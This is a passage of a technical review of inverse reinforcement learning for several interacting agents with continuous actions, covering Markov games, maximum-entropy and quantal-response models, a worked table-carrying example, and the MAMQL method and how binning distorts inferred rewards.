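# Inverse reinforcement learning with several interacting agents and continuous actions

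## Inferring rewards from agents that interact

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from a record of what the agent did. A reward function gives the numerical score that an agent tries to accumulate over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what a natural system optimises.

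Copying how a driver takes one wet corner gives little guidance about the next corner, whereas a reward that trades time against risk applies to both. Most work on inferring rewards deals with a single agent whose surroundings do not respond to it strategically. The problem is harder when several agents act at once, each taking the others into account, and harder still when each chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as forces, speeds or headings.

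Two people walking towards each other in a corridor must each decide which way to step aside and how far. Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues (2018), in *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers*, describe this as a reciprocal coupling in which each walker continuously perceives and responds to the other. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs walk head-on along a marked line, which they could leave only in a short zone in the middle. The two walkers got in each other's way, by making nearly the same sideways movement at nearly the same time, in 9.2% of the analysed trials with a 20 cm zone and 8.3% of those with an 80 cm zone. Sato and colleagues attribute these hesitations to each walker misjudging which side the other meant to take.

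Suppose an observer has only the recorded positions, and one walker steps 30 cm to her left. She may like walking on the left, or she may have no preference and have expected the man coming towards her to keep to his own left, which would let them pass. Both explanations fit the same step but imply different rewards. His step also depended on what he expected of her. In *MA-UITD*, a method for inferring rewards from recordings of social behaviour, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say the central difficulty is that a choice reflects both an agent's preferences and its expectations about others.

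### Markov games and demonstrations

The usual model for this is the Markov game, which Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), took from game theory because the single-agent model leaves no room for a second agent that adapts. A Markov game has a shared state $s$, for instance the positions and velocities of both walkers. At each time step every agent $i$ picks an action $u_i$ from its own set of actions, all of them simultaneously. Together these make up the joint action $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$. The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, u)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$. Each agent has its own reward function $r_i(s, u)$, which may depend on what everyone does, and it tries to maximise

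$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, u_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Papers from control engineering minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

Littman studied the zero-sum case, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The corridor is a general-sum game because both walkers lose from a collision, and each may also have goals that the other does not share.

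A policy $\pi_i(u_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $u_i$ in state $s$. Because all agents act at once, the policy can respond to the state but not to the others' current actions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence $(s_0, u_0, s_1, u_1, \dots)$ of states and joint actions. In the inverse problem, the analyst has a set of demonstrations and must infer the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Some methods also assume that the analyst knows the dynamics or can run a simulator. Zhang and colleagues assume neither, since an experimenter who films foraging animals has only the film.

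### How a single noisy agent chooses

Inferring reward from behaviour requires a model of how reward produces behaviour. The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Recorded people and animals do not always do so, and because the model gives every inferior action a probability of zero, it fails if the data contain even one mistake.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed the solution that most later work has adopted. The method chooses the most random distribution over behaviour, the one with the greatest entropy, among those that match the demonstrations on average in the features that make up the reward. An action's probability then grows exponentially with its expected future reward. In the causal version, an action can depend on the past but not on future chance events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy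 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation in the field.

For continuous actions, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the policy in a form equivalent to this:

$$\pi(u \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,u)/\tau\big)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int \exp\big(Q(s,u')/\tau\big)\,du'.$$

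Here $Q(s,u)$ is the reward the agent can expect from taking $u$ now and continuing with the same policy, including a bonus for the randomness of its later choices. The parameter $\tau$ sets how random the agent's choice is. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the best action, and as $\tau$ grows, the choice approaches a uniform draw. The normaliser, or partition function, $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

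The quantity $Q$ satisfies a recursion, the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,u) = r(s,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \tau \log Z(s).$$

The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form but uses the value of the best action where this one uses $\tau \log Z$. This one is called "soft" because it replaces that maximum with $\tau \log Z$. For example, suppose an agent can choose between three headings, worth 1, 0 and 0. With $\tau = 1$, the normaliser is $Z = e + 1 + 1 \approx 4.72$, so the agent picks the best heading 58% of the time, and the soft value is $\log 4.72 \approx 1.55$. With $\tau = 0.1$, it picks the best heading 99.99% of the time, and the soft value is almost exactly 1, the ordinary maximum.

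The normaliser matters even more in the inverse problem. The log-probability of a demonstrated action is $Q(s,u)/\tau - \log Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ is a total over every action the agent could have taken. Raising the reward of all actions equally increases both terms by the same amount, so a reward can fit the data only by favouring the demonstrated actions over the alternatives. Because $Z$ depends on the reward, it has to be recomputed whenever the candidate reward changes. The normaliser can also be written over whole trajectories. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) describes that version as intractable when states and actions are numerous or continuous and the dynamics are unknown.

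With a finite list of actions, $Z(s)$ is a sum that a computer can calculate term by term. With continuous actions it is an integral, which may be infinite. For example, if an agent can choose any real number and is indifferent among them, the exponential has the same height everywhere, so its integral is infinite and no such policy exists. Haarnoja and colleagues require a finite integral for their convergence result, and Zhang and colleagues allow only bounded sets of continuous actions. The policy also becomes a density instead of a list of probabilities. A density can exceed one, and it gives probabilities only for ranges of actions, such as headings between 10 and 12 degrees.

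A finite integral may still have no closed-form solution. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the soft Bellman update cannot be performed exactly in continuous or very large spaces, and that sampling an action from the resulting policy is intractable in general. The recursion adds to the difficulty because $Q(s,u)$ depends on the soft value of every possible next state, and each of those values requires another integral.

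### What counts as rational when others respond

A single agent always has a best policy, but when several agents interact there may be none until the others' behavior is specified. Littman trained a program to play two-player soccer on a 4-by-5 grid against an opponent that moved at random. The resulting policy won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written player, and none against a challenger trained to beat it. The policy was the same in all three contests, so how good it was depends on the opponent.

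In the corridor, stepping to one's own right works well if the other walker also steps to his right, and badly if he steps to his left. Agent $i$'s expected reward is an average over the others' actions, weighted by their policies. Changing those policies changes the average for each action $u_i$, and therefore the ranking of the actions. The others' rankings depend on agent $i$'s policy in the same way, so we cannot work out the policies one at a time.

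Game theory deals with this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which in a Markov game is a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists whenever each player has finitely many pure strategies. Games with continuous actions do not meet this condition, so showing that they have an equilibrium takes further assumptions or a direct calculation.

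Nash also pointed out that, outside two-person zero-sum games, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs. The corridor has at least two equilibria, one in which everyone keeps right and one in which everyone keeps left. The rewards need not favour either, and two walkers following different equilibria end up face to face.

Like the model of a perfectly rational single agent, Nash equilibrium is a flawed model of recorded behaviour because it assumes that agents never take a suboptimal action. Yu and colleagues call it incompatible with the maximum-entropy model for this reason. The quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) presented in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, removes this conflict. Every player responds noisily, favouring actions with higher expected payoff, and assumes that the others do the same. The equilibrium is a fixed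 point at which the players' expectations match how they all behave. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such equilibria exist in the finite games they studied, and that with exponential noise they approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. They also fitted the model to data from laboratory experiments by maximum likelihood, a task similar to the inverse problem.

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, carry the idea over to continuous states and actions. Every agent's policy has to satisfy

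$$\pi_i(u_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\bar Q_i(s,u_i)/\tau\big)}{\int \exp\big(\bar Q_i(s,u_i')/\tau\big)\,du_i'},$$

where $\bar Q_i(s, u_i)$ is the expected future reward of $u_i$ averaged over what the other agents might do under their own policies. With one agent there is nothing to average over, and this is the maximum-entropy policy again. Mehr and colleagues also prove that these noisy equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which every agent collects a bonus for the entropy of its own policy.

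For play over many steps, Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, give the two-agent version of the soft Bellman equation. With $\tau = 1$, and in the notation used here, it reads

$$\bar Q_i(s,u_i) = \mathbb{E}_{u_j \sim \pi_j,\; s' \sim P}\Big[\, r_i(s,u_i,u_j) + \gamma \log \int \exp \bar Q_i(s',u_i')\,du_i' \Big].$$

The equation differs from the single-agent one only in the average over $u_j$, but this average makes it harder to solve. The policy $\pi_j$ is computed from $\bar Q_j$, which contains an average over $\pi_i$, and $\pi_i$ is computed from $\bar Q_i$, the function on the left of the equation. With continuous actions, each of these averages adds another integral outside the one in the normaliser.

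Noise in the agents' choices does not always determine which equilibrium they are in. In two-player zero-sum Markov games with an entropy bonus, the quantal response equilibrium is unique, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) relies on this. The corridor game is not zero-sum. In a reduced version, each walker chooses right or left, and each receives a reward of 4 if they pass cleanly and 0 if they block each other. At unit noise, this game has three quantal response equilibria, so the same reward function fits three quite different sets of recordings: both walkers keep right about 98% of the time, both keep left about 98% of the time, or both choose each side half the time.

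### A game small enough to solve by hand

Two people face each other, carrying a table, and each shifts sideways once. Let $u_i$ be how far person $i$ moves to their own right, so that a negative number means a move to the left. Since they face each other, the table stays straight when $u_1 + u_2 = 0$. Each has a target $g_i$, and the reward is

$$r_i = -a(u_i - g_i)^2 - c(u_1 + u_2)^2,$$

with $a = 1$ for missing one's own target and $c = 3$ for slanting the table. Person 1 wants to move two units to the right, so $g_1 = 2$. Person 2 wants to stay put, so $g_2 = 0$. There is a single step, hence no future to account for, and the noise is $\tau = 1$.

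Working forwards, suppose person 2's moves have mean $m_2$ and some variance. Averaging person 1's reward over those moves gives

$$-a(u_1 - g_1)^2 - c(u_1 + m_2)^2 + \text{constant},$$

because the variance of $u_2$ adds the same amount whatever person 1 does. This is a quadratic in $u_1$, and completing the square turns it into $-(a+c)(u_1 - m_1)^2$ plus another constant, with

$$m_1 = \frac{a g_1 - c\, m_2}{a + c}.$$

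The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so person 1's policy is Gaussian with mean $m_1$ and variance $1/(2(a+c)) = 1/8$. Apart from the constants, its normaliser is $\sqrt{\pi/(a+c)} \approx 0.89$. The same steps give person 2 a Gaussian policy with mean $m_2 = (a g_2 - c\, m_1)/(a+c)$ and the same variance.

Each mean contains the other. If person 2 stood still on average, person 1 would move 0.5. But person 2 would respond to that by moving $-0.375$, at which person 1 would go to 0.78, and so on in shrinking steps. Solving $m_1 = (2 - 3m_2)/4$ and $m_2 = -3m_1/4$ together gives the resting point:

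$$m_1 = \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 1.14, \qquad m_2 = -\tfrac{6}{7} \approx -0.86.$$

Person 2, who doesn't want to go anywhere, moves 0.86 to the left to keep the table nearly straight. The Nash equilibrium gives the same two values with no spread, so a single recorded shift of 1.1 by person 1 would refute it.

The same example works in reverse for an analyst who has recorded many such shifts, knows the targets and the noise level, and wants to find $a$ and $c$. The observed variance of $1/8$ gives their sum, $a + c = 1/(2 \times 1/8) = 4$. The means give their ratio, because rearranging the formula for $m_1$ yields $a(g_1 - m_1) = c(m_1 + m_2)$. With the observed numbers, this becomes $\tfrac{6}{7}a = \tfrac{2}{7}c$, so $c = 3a$. Hence $a = 1$ and $c = 3$. Person 2's data give the same ratio. In real recordings, a clear disagreement between the two ratios would suggest that the carriers weigh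 things differently or that the model is wrong.

Without noise, both carriers would have played the Nash equilibrium exactly, and the means would still have given $c = 3a$, but the data would not have fixed the scale of the weights. A sampling error in the variance changes this scale but not the ratio. For example, an estimate of 0.15 instead of 0.125 gives $a \approx 0.83$ and $c = 2.5$. If the analyst did not know $\tau$, the variance would determine the two weights only relative to $\tau$.

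Knowing the targets matters even more. Take two people who do not care about the table, with $c = 0$, $a = 4$ and targets of $8/7$ and $-6/7$. Their policies are identical to those of the careful carriers, including the variance. Correlations in the data would not distinguish the two pairs, because each agent draws its action independently at a quantal response equilibrium, so the careful carriers' shifts are also uncorrelated with each other across trials. The pairs would behave differently only if something changed. If person 1's target became 0, a careful person 2 would on average stay put, while an indifferent one would still move 0.86 to the left. This is an instance of the reward ambiguity that Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find to be worse with several agents than with one.

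The derivation took only a few lines of algebra because the reward is quadratic. Its average over the other person's moves was also quadratic, so the exponential of that average was a Gaussian, whose integral has a formula. Finding the equilibrium then meant solving for two unknown means. Mehr and colleagues show that policies remain Gaussian over many time steps if the reward is quadratic and the dynamics are linear.

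A quadratic cannot represent the penalty for a collision, which is large when two walkers are close and vanishes when they are far apart. In the corridor example, let $x_i$ be walker $i$'s sideways position in the room, and let $-c\exp(-(x_1 - x_2)^2)$ replace the table term. If walker 2 stands at 0 and walker 1 also prefers 0, then with $a = 1$ and $c = 3$ walker 1's policy has two peaks, near $x_1 = \pm 1.05$, with a dip between them. The policy's normaliser has no simple formula, and its mean is zero, the position walker 1 is trying to avoid. Once walker 2 also responds to walker 1, the unknowns are two entire curves, each defined by an integral over the other. A computer can still compute these integrals numerically for two people and one sideways step, but it has to do so again for each reward the analyst tries.

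## Why continuous actions and several agents are rarely studied together

Most research on inferring rewards, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), deals with one agent, or with several agents that each have a short list of possible actions. Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023) write in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that "research on multi-agent IRL with continuous action spaces is limited". They cite three papers on the combination, the earliest by Yu and colleagues (2019). They add that earlier work on animal behaviour divides the actions into a finite set, linearises the dynamics, or uses on-policy methods, which need newly simulated behaviour at each update. They consider all three approaches unsuitable when the computation is demanding.

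The remark about animal behaviour rests on only four papers, and Zhang and colleagues class at least one of these, by Ashwood and colleagues, as single-agent work. The 44 references of the 2023 paper also omit a closer precedent, a method for two interacting agents with continuous actions that Muench and colleagues published in 2020. The list of earlier work was short partly because of this omission.

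Other researchers nevertheless describe the field similarly. In 2019, Yu and colleagues called multi-agent problems "less commonly investigated" and noted that most existing methods assumed a special reward structure, such as full cooperation or a zero-sum game. Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues still found few methods to build on. Of these, Haynam and colleagues' MAMQL handles only discrete actions, and Tian and colleagues list continuous states and actions as a limitation of their method. Zhang and colleagues do not cite the 2023 fish-school paper, so even researchers working on the same combination can miss each other's work.

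Wälchli and colleagues also leave out part of the problem, because their method does not have to infer a separate reward function for each agent. All their simulated fish share one reward function, which each fish applies to its own surroundings, and the learned policy maximises the average reward over the school.

### How the difficulties multiply

For each reward they try, analysts must compute new integrals for the normaliser if actions are continuous, and must also find a new equilibrium if there are several agents. Finding that equilibrium can take many rounds, each of which requires integrals for every agent.

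Even writing down the probability of the recorded behaviour is difficult. Yu and colleagues point out that the usual equilibrium concepts define the agents' joint policy only implicitly, as the solution to a set of constraints, so there is no explicit likelihood to maximise. They therefore proposed a different equilibrium concept, but still had to approximate both the joint likelihood and the normaliser.

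Dividing the actions into a finite set turns the integral into a sum, but the number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each action has two dimensions and the analyst allows ten values per dimension, one agent has 100 possible actions, two agents have 10,000 joint actions, and three have a million. A school of 25 fish has $10^{50}$.

This number appears directly in a result by Freihaut and Ramponi on how much data an analyst needs to recover the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the observed behaviour counts as rational. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

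$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}|U_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|U_i|$ the number of actions open to agent $i$, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits how much an agent could still gain by deviating from the recovered policies. The bound applies to an algorithm that samples every state and joint action equally often. It is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need far less data, but halving the width of the bins in the example above would still multiply it by 16 for two agents and by 64 for three.

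Sampling avoids the grid but adds other computation. Wälchli and colleagues estimate the normaliser from stored trajectories, which requires evaluating each trajectory under every policy that produced the others. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of trajectories, so they keep only the latest 512.

Adding agents also leaves more of each agent's reward undetermined. In a one-step game where each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, agent $i$'s reward table has $k^n$ entries, one for every joint action. The analyst observes how often the agent chose each of its own $k$ actions. Under the quantal response model with a known noise level, these frequencies give only the $k-1$ differences between the actions' average rewards. With ten actions, the analyst therefore has nine equations. A lone agent has ten unknown rewards, so these equations determine everything except a constant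 added to all the rewards, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. A second agent raises the number of unknowns to 100 and a third to 1,000, while the number of equations for agent $i$ stays at nine.

The same thing can happen with continuous actions, even when the game is simple enough to solve exactly. In *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) study two players who steer a single number towards zero. Each player's cost has three weights: one on the distance from zero, one on the player's own effort and one on the other player's effort. A lone player's cost would have only the first two, and perfect observation would determine them up to a common scale. Adding the second player adds a weight to each cost but no further equation to determine it. They drew 1,000 alternative sets of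 weights for each player, none of them the true set. The observed behaviour was an equilibrium for all one million pairings.

The analyst could try to avoid the equilibrium by inferring each agent's reward separately and treating the other agents as part of the environment. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) tried this on an abstract game of soccer with two opposing players in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*. They found that the single-agent approach did much worse than their own method, which models both players, and they suspect that it fails to capture information about the equilibrium. The single-agent approach infers the player's reward averaged over the opponent's actions, and that average changes when the opponent's policy does.

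### Finite games, few recordings and missing simulators

The early work on several agents dealt with finite games, and many of the field's tools still do. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Natarajan and colleagues with first extending inverse reinforcement learning to several agents, in a 2010 study of agents under a central controller. Lin and colleagues note that this approach doesn't deal with competing agents or use a game-theoretic model. *Computational Rationalization* (2011) brought in game theory for single-stage games by combining maximum entropy with regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by acting differently. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) is part of later work by Lin, Beling and Cogill on games with many steps.

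Lin and colleagues assume the analyst knows both players' policies. They look for the most plausible rewards under which neither player would gain by switching to another action. This gives a quadratic optimisation problem with a constraint for each alternative action in each state. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, but continuous actions would create infinitely many constraints.

Later work has kept some of these practices. Freihaut and Ramponi's data bound assumes finite sets of states and actions. Yu and colleagues aim to handle continuous actions, but they define their equilibrium with sums over a list of actions.

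Most benchmarks also have finite action sets. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two others on three games with discrete actions. On the continuous versions, they compared it only with the expert policies that produced the demonstrations. In a game where two agents must cover two landmarks, the recovered policies scored −36.8 and the experts −33.3. Without a competing method's score, it is hard to tell whether that gap is small for a problem of this difficulty.

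Recordings of real agents interacting are scarce in this research. Wälchli and colleagues took their demonstrations, 50 trajectories of 25 fish, from a computer model of schooling. Muench and colleagues simulated a pedestrian and a car at a zebra crossing and left real traffic data to future work. Zhang and colleagues analysed real mice, but their comparison of leaders and followers used only five pairs. Their simulated datasets each contain 500 to 4,000 episodes.

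Many methods also need a simulator. Wälchli and colleagues used five million simulated interactions to learn the reward of their fish. They had a simulator because the schooling model that produced the demonstrations also specified how the fish move. Zhang and colleagues note that a faithful simulator of real animals is often difficult to build because researchers only partly understand the dynamics of the behaviour.

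### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers study nearly the same problem, but they call it inverse optimal control when there is one agent and inverse dynamic games when there are several. They call the agents players and the actions controls. Their actions are usually continuous, since a control is often a force or a torque.

In *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Inga, Bischoff and colleagues extend the maximum-entropy model to any number of players with continuous states and controls. They test it in a simulation where a ball rolls along a beam and two players each apply a torque to tilt it. They cite earlier work that inferred objectives from an equilibrium, including a 1989 chapter on the preferences of European central bankers, published 11 years before Ng and Russell's paper.

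Control engineers have gone further partly because they assume more. They usually take the dynamics as known, which is reasonable for a beam or a car but less so for a mouse. They also rely heavily on linear-quadratic games, in which the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and matrix equations give the equilibrium. Outside that case they face the same obstacles as other researchers. Inga and colleagues call the integral over all trajectories intractable and replace the cost with a quadratic approximation around the recorded behaviour. They also say that an equilibrium in which players respond to the current state is generally difficult to compute, even when the costs are known. Their method for such equilibria therefore requires the analyst to know the players' control laws or estimate them from the recordings.

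Citations between the two fields run mostly in one direction. Inga and colleagues cite Ng and Russell, Ziebart, Natarajan and Lin. Günther and colleagues cite Natarajan, Yu, MAMQL and the 2021 journal version of the method by Muench and colleagues, but explain that these methods use discrete time steps and so do not apply to their own continuous-time problem.

There are few citations in the other direction. Wälchli and colleagues cite no work on inverse dynamic games, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Freihaut and Ramponi discuss any in their related-work sections. Zhang and colleagues cite only the method of Muench and colleagues, which uses mathematics from control but was developed in research on automated driving.

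The claim that continuous actions and several agents are rarely studied together is therefore too broad. There is an established literature on players with quadratic costs and known linear dynamics, but much less on agents with unknown dynamics and rewards that can take any form, such as a penalty for collisions.

The table compares the main approaches. A local solution holds only near the recorded behaviour, while a global one covers the whole state space. The methods that train neural networks produce global policies, but training is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

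| Approach | Example | Known dynamics needed | Simulator needed | Local or global solution | Agents and actions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete or discretised actions | MAMQL, as described and tested by Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Global, no guarantee | 2 agents; 9 directions each in one game |
| On-policy adversarial learning | Yu and colleagues | No | Yes | Global, no guarantee | 2 or 3 agents; main paper gives no action dimension |
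| Off-policy learning | Wälchli and colleagues | No | Yes | Global, no guarantee | 25 agents; 2 dimensions each |
| Offline learning | Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Global, but unreliable far from recorded states | 2 agents; 2 dimensions each |
| Linearised dynamics | Muench and colleagues | Yes | No | Local | 2 agents; 2 dimensions each |
| Inverse dynamic game with approximated costs | Inga and colleagues | Yes | No | Local unless the game is linear-quadratic | 2 agents; 1 dimension each |
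| Inverse linear-quadratic game | Günther and colleagues | Yes | No | Global for linear-quadratic games | 2 agents; 1 dimension each |

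## Dividing continuous actions into a finite set

The most direct way to handle continuous actions is to replace them with a finite set. For example, sorting the walkers' sideways steps into bins 10 cm wide turns the corridor problem into a finite game, so an analyst can use the methods built for such games.

The normaliser becomes a sum, which a computer can evaluate whatever the shape of the reward. The two-peaked policy in the corridor has a normaliser with no simple formula, but adding up the exponential at 13 evenly spaced points between −3 and 3 and multiplying by the spacing of 0.5 gives 0.3184, which is correct to four decimal places. The reward doesn't have to be smooth either, because the sum uses only its values. A method that relies on slopes learns nothing from a penalty that jumps from 0 to 5 when two walkers come within half a metre of each other, because the slope is zero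 on both sides of the jump.

If the states are also finite, dynamic programming can solve the game for a candidate reward. It works backwards from the last time step, computing each state's soft value from the values already found. With several agents, it has to solve a one-step game at every state. Because that game is finite, McKelvey and Palfrey's theorem guarantees that it has a quantal response equilibrium. The solution covers the whole grid, so it can serve as a reference for approximate methods, as value iteration did for the linearised method of Muench and colleagues.

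A global solution also uses evidence that a local one ignores. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, infer a single agent's reward only from its shape near the demonstrations. They give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. They consider it an advantage that their method can learn from such a driver, since people may find locally good demonstrations easier to give. But if the driver took a longer route to avoid a school, only a method that compares whole routes could infer that preference.

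### Counting the actions

If $n$ agents each have $d$ action dimensions, and each dimension is divided into $k$ bins, there are $k^{dn}$ joint actions. For example, four agents that each move in two dimensions, with 11 bins per dimension, have $11^8$ (about 214 million) joint actions in every state.

An agent doesn't need a separate probability for each of these, because its policy depends only on $\bar Q_i(s,u_i)$, the value of each of its own actions averaged over the others' choices. That leaves $k^d$ values per agent, which is 121 in this example, or 484 for all four agents. Computing the averages exactly still takes all 214 million terms, since each of the 121 actions requires a sum over the other three agents' 1.8 million combinations. Sampling the others' actions, either from the recordings or from learned policies, avoids computing every term.

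Averaging removes the number of agents from the exponent but leaves the number of action dimensions. A robot arm with seven joints and 11 bins per joint has $11^7$ actions, about 19 million, even with no other agents. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) made the same point with the coarsest useful grid, where each joint can push one way, push the other way or do nothing, and seven joints still have $3^7$ = 2,187 actions.

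In *CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, agents learned to reach targets with a seven-jointed arm when each joint had five possible angles, or 78,125 combinations. With nine angles per joint, there were about 4.8 million combinations, more than an agent could explore within the training budget. These agents were given their reward and only had to learn a policy, whereas an inverse method also has to find the reward.

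The number of states is a separate problem. Levine and Koltun point out that computing the normaliser by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, takes time exponential in the dimension of the state space. Two walkers, each with a position and a velocity in the plane, have eight state dimensions between them, so a grid with ten values per dimension would have 100 million states. The same problem limits the method of Tian and colleagues, which runs value iteration for several levels of strategic reasoning. Neural networks can avoid the grid by estimating values directly from continuous positions and speeds, and recent discrete methods do this while keeping a finite list of actions.

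### Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning

The leading example is Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL), which Haynam and colleagues introduced in 2025. MAMQL learns a marginalised critic for each agent. This neural network estimates $\bar Q_i$, which determines the agent's maximum-entropy policy.

The training objective comes from a single-agent method. Older methods often search for a reward in an outer loop and for the best policy under that reward in an inner one. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found that both loops can be replaced by a search over $Q$ alone, because $Q$ determines the policy and the reward. With the noise level set to 1, their method maximises

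$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,u) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{u}\exp Q(s,u).$$

The expression inside $\phi$ is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward, so the first term favours a $Q$ that implies high rewards for the demonstrators' actions. The function $\phi$ is concave, and a typical choice is $\phi(x) = x - x^2/(4\alpha)$, which stops the rewards from growing without limit. The second term subtracts the value of the starting states. Raising $Q$ for an action that nobody took raises $V$, which lowers the objective.

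Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in $Q$, so any local maximum is also global. The proof treats $Q$ as a table whose entries can vary independently, so it does not carry over to the weights of a neural network. It also assumes a fixed environment. Haynam and colleagues connect the optimal marginalised critics to this single-agent problem and train each agent's critic with the same objective, but each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies, which change during training.

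For a single agent, Garg and colleagues recover the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $Q$. Doing the same with a marginalised critic gives agent $i$'s reward averaged over the other agents' actions. In the version of the game *Gems* that Zhang and colleagues used, a purple gem is worth 6 to each of two agents, but only if they collect it together, which ends the episode. The average reward for going to the gem is 3 if the partner comes half the time and zero if the partner stops coming, although the agent's preferences haven't changed. Zhang and colleagues, whose offline method outscored MAMQL on three discrete games, note that MAMQL obtains its explicit rewards through a separate reconstruction loss. They add that its training samples new behaviour from the learned policies, so the method needs a simulator.

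Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated settings:

- *Gems* is a grid world in which two agents can collect gems of their own or cooperate to collect purple ones.
- In *Overcooked*, two cooks in a cramped kitchen complete a three-stage task that takes about 50 steps in the right order.
- The driving task has four cars at a four-way intersection. A car earns 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 for a collision.

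The datasets contained 20,000, 2,000 and 70,000 recorded steps respectively. One baseline was behavioural cloning, which copies each agent's actions without inferring a reward. Two others used the inverse soft-Q objective of Garg and colleagues, one for each agent separately and the other with a critic that takes all agents' actions as input. The last was the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues. The table gives average returns over 1,000 test episodes.

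| Method | *Gems*, per agent | *Overcooked* | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts that produced the data | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Inverse soft-Q, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Inverse soft-Q, joint critic | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial method of Yu and colleagues | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

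MAMQL scored highest in all three settings and nearly matched the experts at the intersection, but in the kitchen it reached only 54% of their score. The most informative comparison is with the joint critic, which uses the same objective and also takes the other agents into account. In *Gems*, the joint critic's agents went only for purple gems, while MAMQL's also picked up their own gems on the way. MAMQL converged in 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, and the joint critic in 31,000 to 45,000. The figure for the adversarial method is exactly 100,000 in every setting, which, given its scores, looks more like a training limit than a point of convergence.

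Haynam and colleagues also report that the error in MAMQL's recovered rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. They measured this error as the mean squared difference from the true reward, which they knew only because simulated agents produced all the data.

These results don't show how well MAMQL works when continuous actions are divided into bins. The driving task comes closest to testing this, since its states are continuous and real drivers control speed continuously. But its cars can only slow down, hold their speed or speed up, which gives the four cars 81 joint actions. The expert cars had the same three options, so their recorded actions didn't have to be rounded.

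The method needs a finite list of actions because it sums over all of an agent's actions to compute $V$ each time training uses it. Garg and colleagues say that $V$ can be computed exactly only with discrete actions. For continuous ones, they train a second network to approximate the policy and estimate $V$ from its actions. This works well for single agents. On a simulated humanoid, their method scored 5,227 after one demonstration, compared with the expert's 5,313. MAMQL could in principle do the same with an extra network for each agent, but its normaliser would no longer be exact.

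### How binning distorts the inferred weights

The example of two people carrying a table shows how rounding affects an inferred reward. Each person's shifts had a variance of 0.125, which gave $a + c = 4$, and the average shifts gave $c = 3a$, so $a = 1$ and $c = 3$.

Now suppose the analyst first sorts the shifts into bins of width $h = 0.5$ and records only the middle of each bin. The rounding error is spread almost evenly across a bin, so it adds about $h^2/12 \approx 0.021$ to the variance. The averages hardly change. The analyst therefore still finds the correct ratio, but the sum comes out as

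$$a + c = \frac{1}{2 \times (0.125 + 0.021)} \approx 3.43.$$

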